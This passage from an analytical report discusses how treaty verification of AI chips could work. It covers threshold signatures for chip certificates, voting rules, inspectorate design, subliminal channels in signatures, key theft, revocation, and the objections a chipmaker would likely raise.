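
A false certificate could go unnoticed for years, whereas everyone would notice a refusal within a day and could start negotiating. This favors a high *t*, but a factory that stops whenever one neutral country gives in to pressure would not last long under a treaty. For device certificates, 3 of 5 with three neutral holders seems the best compromise in the table.

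Requiring the chipmaker's own signature also favors the bloc where the chipmaker is based. If that is bloc A, its government can block every certificate by ordering the company not to sign, which B cannot do. To forge a certificate, A needs only enough inspectorates, while B and the neutral countries would also need the chipmaker.

If the holders sign separately, B can also protect itself by programming its officials' software to reject any certificate that B's own inspectorate has not signed, whatever the treaty says. B can do this because its officials check certificates on their own computers. An ordinary threshold signature would not give B this option, because the officials cannot tell which holders made it. The voting rule would still determine which certificates the treaty obliged B to accept, and so which side was in breach when B rejected one.

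### Voting rules written for updates

Aarne and Petrie worked out voting rules for the related decision of when a guarantee processor should accept new rules about what its AI chip may do. In their basic version, every member of a small group of approvers has to sign each update to these rules. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and smaller states could share one seat. Each update expires after a period such as three months, and a device whose update has expired locks down. To stop one approver from using the threat of a lockdown as leverage, a majority can extend the current update.

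As an alternative, Aarne and Petrie consider a supermajority, in which *k* of *n* votes are enough and some states may have more votes than others. They expect major states to resist this, because the other states could vote together to restrict a type of chip that mainly one state uses. A major state would therefore insist on enough votes to block a decision. Aarne and Petrie give that number as *n* − *k*, but it is *n* − *k* + 1. Under a 5-of-7 rule, two refusals still leave the five votes needed, so blocking takes three.

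Unanimity suits updates better than device certificates. If the approvers cannot agree on an update, a majority can keep the old rules in force and the chips keep running, but a new chip has no old certificate to extend if the signers disagree. A certificate also records where a key is, so the treaty could limit the grounds for refusing to sign to factual ones, such as a missing wafer record or a broken seal.

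Unanimous approval with majority extension would also work well one level up, for the certificates of the factories' signing machines. Every bloc would have to agree before a new factory or machine joined the scheme, but a majority could extend the approval of an existing one. This does not remove the hostage problem entirely. Aarne and Petrie point out that with three blocs, two could together refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

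They also discuss licences that a chip needs to run. If a licence from any one of several major states is enough, the states can switch off a chip only if they all agree. The same rule would defeat the purpose of certificates, because any one of those states could certify a laptop as a genuine AI chip.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs. Otherwise, an approver could sign a strict new update in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If the inspectorates' signing devices also numbered their signatures, a secret co-signature would leave a gap in the public sequence. But the other parties would have to trust the device to keep count, so they would want to inspect it.

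### National and neutral inspectorates

Baker and colleagues compare verification by a rival state with verification by a third party. The inspected state can more easily trust a third party to act in good faith and not steal secrets or sabotage equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up, and it lacks the intelligence services of a major state. Baker and colleagues mention intelligence sharing as a partial remedy and suggest intermediate arrangements, such as a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

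Nuclear inspection already depends on intelligence sharing. National intelligence agencies voluntarily tip off international inspectors about possible secret facilities, which the inspectors then investigate, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

The neutral holders would therefore be the least likely to lie about certificates, but also the least able to tell when the factory was doing so. Suppose B learns from a spy that a factory is wiring laptops to its sockets. B's inspectorate can refuse to sign, but if any three of the five shares are enough, the neutral holders and A can outvote it, and B may not want to reveal its source. One solution would be to let any holder demand an immediate recount at the factory without giving a reason. If the tip were right, the witnesses would find the wiring themselves.

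### Sensors that neither side trusted

Engineers faced a similar problem when they designed seismic stations to verify limits on nuclear testing. One state, the monitor, would place sensors on the territory of another, the host, to detect underground explosions. The monitor needed to know that the host had not altered the data. The host wanted to read everything that left its territory, and other countries might have to judge a dispute.

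Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US Sandia National Laboratories, described a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He assumed that the sensors worked and considered only attacks on the data, such as forging, changing or resending it. The system links two or more private authentication channels, so each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. All the data can be public. Nobody can forge the data undetectably unless all the parties collude, and no party acting alone can undermine the others' confidence in it.

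In the terms used for signing shares, forgery requires *n* of *n* parties to cooperate. This rule gives the strongest possible protection against false data, and certificates could follow it if every party had to sign each one. But the drawback would be much greater in a chip factory, where any single party could then stop production by withholding its signature.

Simmons also found that a signature can carry a hidden message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo would send a signed message, and the Soviet Union had to be able to confirm that the United States had not forged it. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a sealed unit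 in each silo would have contained sensors and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. Trucks would have moved 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying only a dummy load.

Simmons realized that a module could be designed to hide information about a missile's location in its replies. Ten bits would be enough to number all 1,000 silos. The National Security Agency accepted that this worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never adopted the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Some of the history is uncertain. ScienceBlogs could not reconstruct exactly how the hidden message would have worked, and reports that a reader questioned whether the missiles were Minutemen.

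In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that a sender can use some of a message's authentication bits to carry a hidden message, but this weakens the authentication. For example, with 20 bits of authentication, a random forgery has about a one in a million chance of passing. If ten of those bits carry a hidden message, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. The hidden message can be extremely hard to detect. ECDSA has the same weakness because of its random number *k*.

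### Examining a foreign signing device

Suppose bloc B's inspectorate puts its signing device inside a factory in bloc A, and the device uses ECDSA on a 384-bit curve. B keeps a copy of the device's signing key at home, so it can recover *k* from every signature. Each *k* can hide 48 bytes, so 4,000 certificates per shift could carry 192 kilobytes out of the factory. The device could report the factory's yield this way, or anything a concealed microphone or radio receiver had picked up. A would want to examine the device before allowing it into the building.

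But B would then have to worry about what A had done to it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), a paper on equipment for nuclear inspections, warns that the host's examination is an excellent opportunity to tamper because it may involve intrusive access, perhaps with no inspector present.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests a way around this for equipment that measures warheads. The inspectors supply *n* copies, the host takes *n* − 2 of them apart, and the two sides use the remaining two interchangeably. The host never opens a device that will go into service. If the inspectors have rigged two copies, the chance that both escape is

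2/[*n*(*n* − 1)],

or about 0.5% with 20 copies. For a signing device, this figure is too reassuring, because one rigged copy is enough to leak secrets. The chance that a single rigged copy is among the last two is 2/*n*, which is 10% with 20 copies, and it would take 200 copies to reduce it to 1%. B should also create its signing key only after A has chosen which copies to open, so that A cannot find the key in any of them.

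The choice of signature scheme can close the channel altogether. RSA, in the form used for the DNSSEC root key, and BLS allow only one valid signature per message, so the device cannot hide data in its choice of signature. Ed25519 is less safe than it may appear, because an outsider who doesn't know the private key cannot check that the device followed the rules that fix *k* for each message. If the parties have to use ECDSA, the host can help generate *k*, as the browser does in *True2F*. The factory should also release signatures in a fixed order at fixed times, so that the device cannot signal through its delays.

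An even simpler precaution is to keep the device out of the factory, as the worked issuing policy does. The factory writes the request and sends it to B's inspectorate, so B's device receives only what the request contains. The machines that contribute random numbers to each chip's key still have to be on site, but they only need to send home a list of public keys, which the factory can compare with its own list before anything is sent.

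### When a holder refuses to sign

A bloc might stop signing to freeze the chip supply, especially if it already had more certified chips than its rival. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse version, in which a state finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to approve updates for everyone else's chips. If chips sell for $25,000 each, a factory that makes 4,000 per shift would have $100 million worth of unsigned chips after one shift without signing.

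When three of the five holders must sign, signing can continue despite one or two refusals, but three refusals stop it. No cryptographic method can force a holder to sign. The treaty could lower the threshold to two automatically after, say, 14 days of unexplained refusals, but a bloc that wanted to forge certificates would then have a reason to provoke a dispute. With a threshold of two, bloc A would need the help of only one of the three neutral holders to forge a certificate, and would have a 27% chance of succeeding.

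It would be safer to let the chips leave without their co-signatures. The policy in the worked example kept each chip in its socket until two inspectorates had signed, but the co-signatures are in a separate file, so they can be added later. The factory would install the chipmaker's certificate and finish the chip. The buyer could then use it at a declared site under an inspector's seal, and the official would count it as unverified until the holders had settled the dispute. This would protect the factory's income, but verification would get weaker with every chip delivered this way.

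### When a state leaves

If a neutral country leaves a 3-of-5 arrangement, the other four can still sign, but any two of them can now block a signature. If a second country leaves, any one of the remaining three can block. The treaty should therefore name substitutes in advance. With a threshold key, the remaining holders can issue new shares, including one for the substitute, without changing the public key. They would also have to erase their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have.

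With separate keys, the official's software replaces the departing inspectorate's public key with the substitute's. The former member could still sign new certificates and backdate them, so the software should accept its signature only on certificates that were already in the other parties' logs when it left. Some of those certificates might have too few signatures without the former member's. If two of three signatures are required and each inspectorate misses 1% of certificates because of maintenance, about 2% of certificates, or 20,000 out of a million, would depend on the former member's signature. The other two inspectorates could add the missing signatures from their records, without touching any chips.

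If one of the two rival blocs leaves, the scheme loses most of its purpose, and issuing new shares won't restore it. The other bloc most needs early warning. A factory in the departing state would keep its signing machine, so the treaty body should revoke that machine's certificate at once and reject any device certificate that is not in the log.

### When someone loses or seizes a share

A 3-of-5 arrangement can still sign after losing two shares, but not three. Backups reduce that risk but create more copies that thieves could steal. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several locations for a related system, in which chips need regular licences to run. To limit theft, he would require several independent parties to act together to use the keys, and he would give each batch of chips a different key.

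If a government seizes one share, the holders can replace all the shares before it gets the two more it needs. Replacing the shares every quarter would also force a thief to collect three within the same quarter. Once someone has three, replacing the shares no longer helps, and the parties need a new key. If each quarter's chips had their own key, the theft would cast doubt on the certificates of about 250,000 chips instead of the million made in a year.

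If the stolen shares belonged to the root key, the parties would have to replace that key, as in the DNSSEC key changes, and re-sign the factory machines' certificates with the new one.

### Chips certified before a breach

When the treaty body discovers a breach, it has to decide what to do about the chips that already have certificates. If thieves stole signing keys on a known date, certificates logged before then are still good. If the date is uncertain, inspectors can draw certificates at random from the doubtful period and ask the owners to produce the chips. If 1% of those certificates were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

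A factory that copied device keys would cause far more damage. Inspecting the chips would not show which keys had been copied, and a key burned into fuses cannot be replaced. Revoking a quarter's production, at $25,000 per chip, would take $6.25 billion worth of chips out of verified use. The treaty body would be under heavy pressure to find the evidence too weak. Designers could reduce the loss by leaving fuse space for a second key, which the chip could generate later in front of new witnesses.

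A treaty must also settle who can revoke certificates. NVIDIA now answers revocation queries by itself, and under a treaty that would let one company, or its government, cast doubt on a rival's chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A natural threshold for revoking a certificate is *n* − *t* + 1 share holders, since that many could have prevented it from being signed.

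The main options have different costs:

| Option | Cost to the chipmaker | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement shares | A short pause in signing, at most | None | A meeting of the holders, and trust that they erased the old shares |
| Time-limited approval of factory machines | Production may stop if renewal is late | Late deliveries | Regular signing ceremonies |
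| Time-limited device certificates | Support for old chips for years | Chips lose their verified status if the holders refuse renewal | Millions of renewals a year |
| Revocation | Replacement chips and claims for damages | Chips that no longer count as verified | Investigations, appeals and an up-to-date list |
| New root key | New certificates for its signing machines | None, if device certificates remain valid | A new ceremony and new software for officials |

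Short-lived approvals for factory machines and long-lived certificates for devices would give a hostile group of shareholders in the signing key much less power than annually renewed device certificates. With annual renewal, a group that could block new certificates could also withdraw recognition from every chip already in use. Time-limited device certificates would let a doubtful chip lose its status without anyone having to revoke it, but renewal would not expose copied keys.

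### What a chipmaker would object to

None of the proposals for AI chips quotes a chipmaker's objections, so I inferred the ones below from what the scheme would require of a company.

The company would worry about secrecy, because inspectors would see its production line, count its wafers, and learn its yield and sales. Signers need much less information. A signing request can consist of an identifier, a public key, and records showing that the key was properly made, with no customer's name or design file. The treaty could bar competitors from seeing the logs and allow only a hash of each day's entries to be published.

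Inspecting the circuits would require the company to disclose its designs, which is much harder to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that greater confidence in a product's security might partly compensate companies for this. Baker notes that in nuclear arms control, nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. This shows that governments will give up important secrets when they consider the danger great enough. The precedent is less reassuring for a company, whose competitors could use its chip designs to take its customers.

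Signing should cause little delay in normal operation, because the signatures take far less time than the chip spends in its socket. The company would worry more about a political dispute stopping its factory, so the co-signatures should be able to follow later. The treaty could also begin with one product line. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. But starting small is risky. An early nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

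This literature has no ready answer to who would be liable when something goes wrong. An inspector's machine might ruin a batch of chips, or the treaty body might revoke good certificates by mistake. The company might have to pay customers whose chips lost their verified status because of a dispute between governments. Each co-signature could state exactly what its signer had checked, which would limit the signer's responsibility to those checks. Member states could also pay into a fund for mistaken revocations. Neither measure would settle who was at fault when a chip and an inspector's machine disagreed, and *True2F* leaves that problem open.
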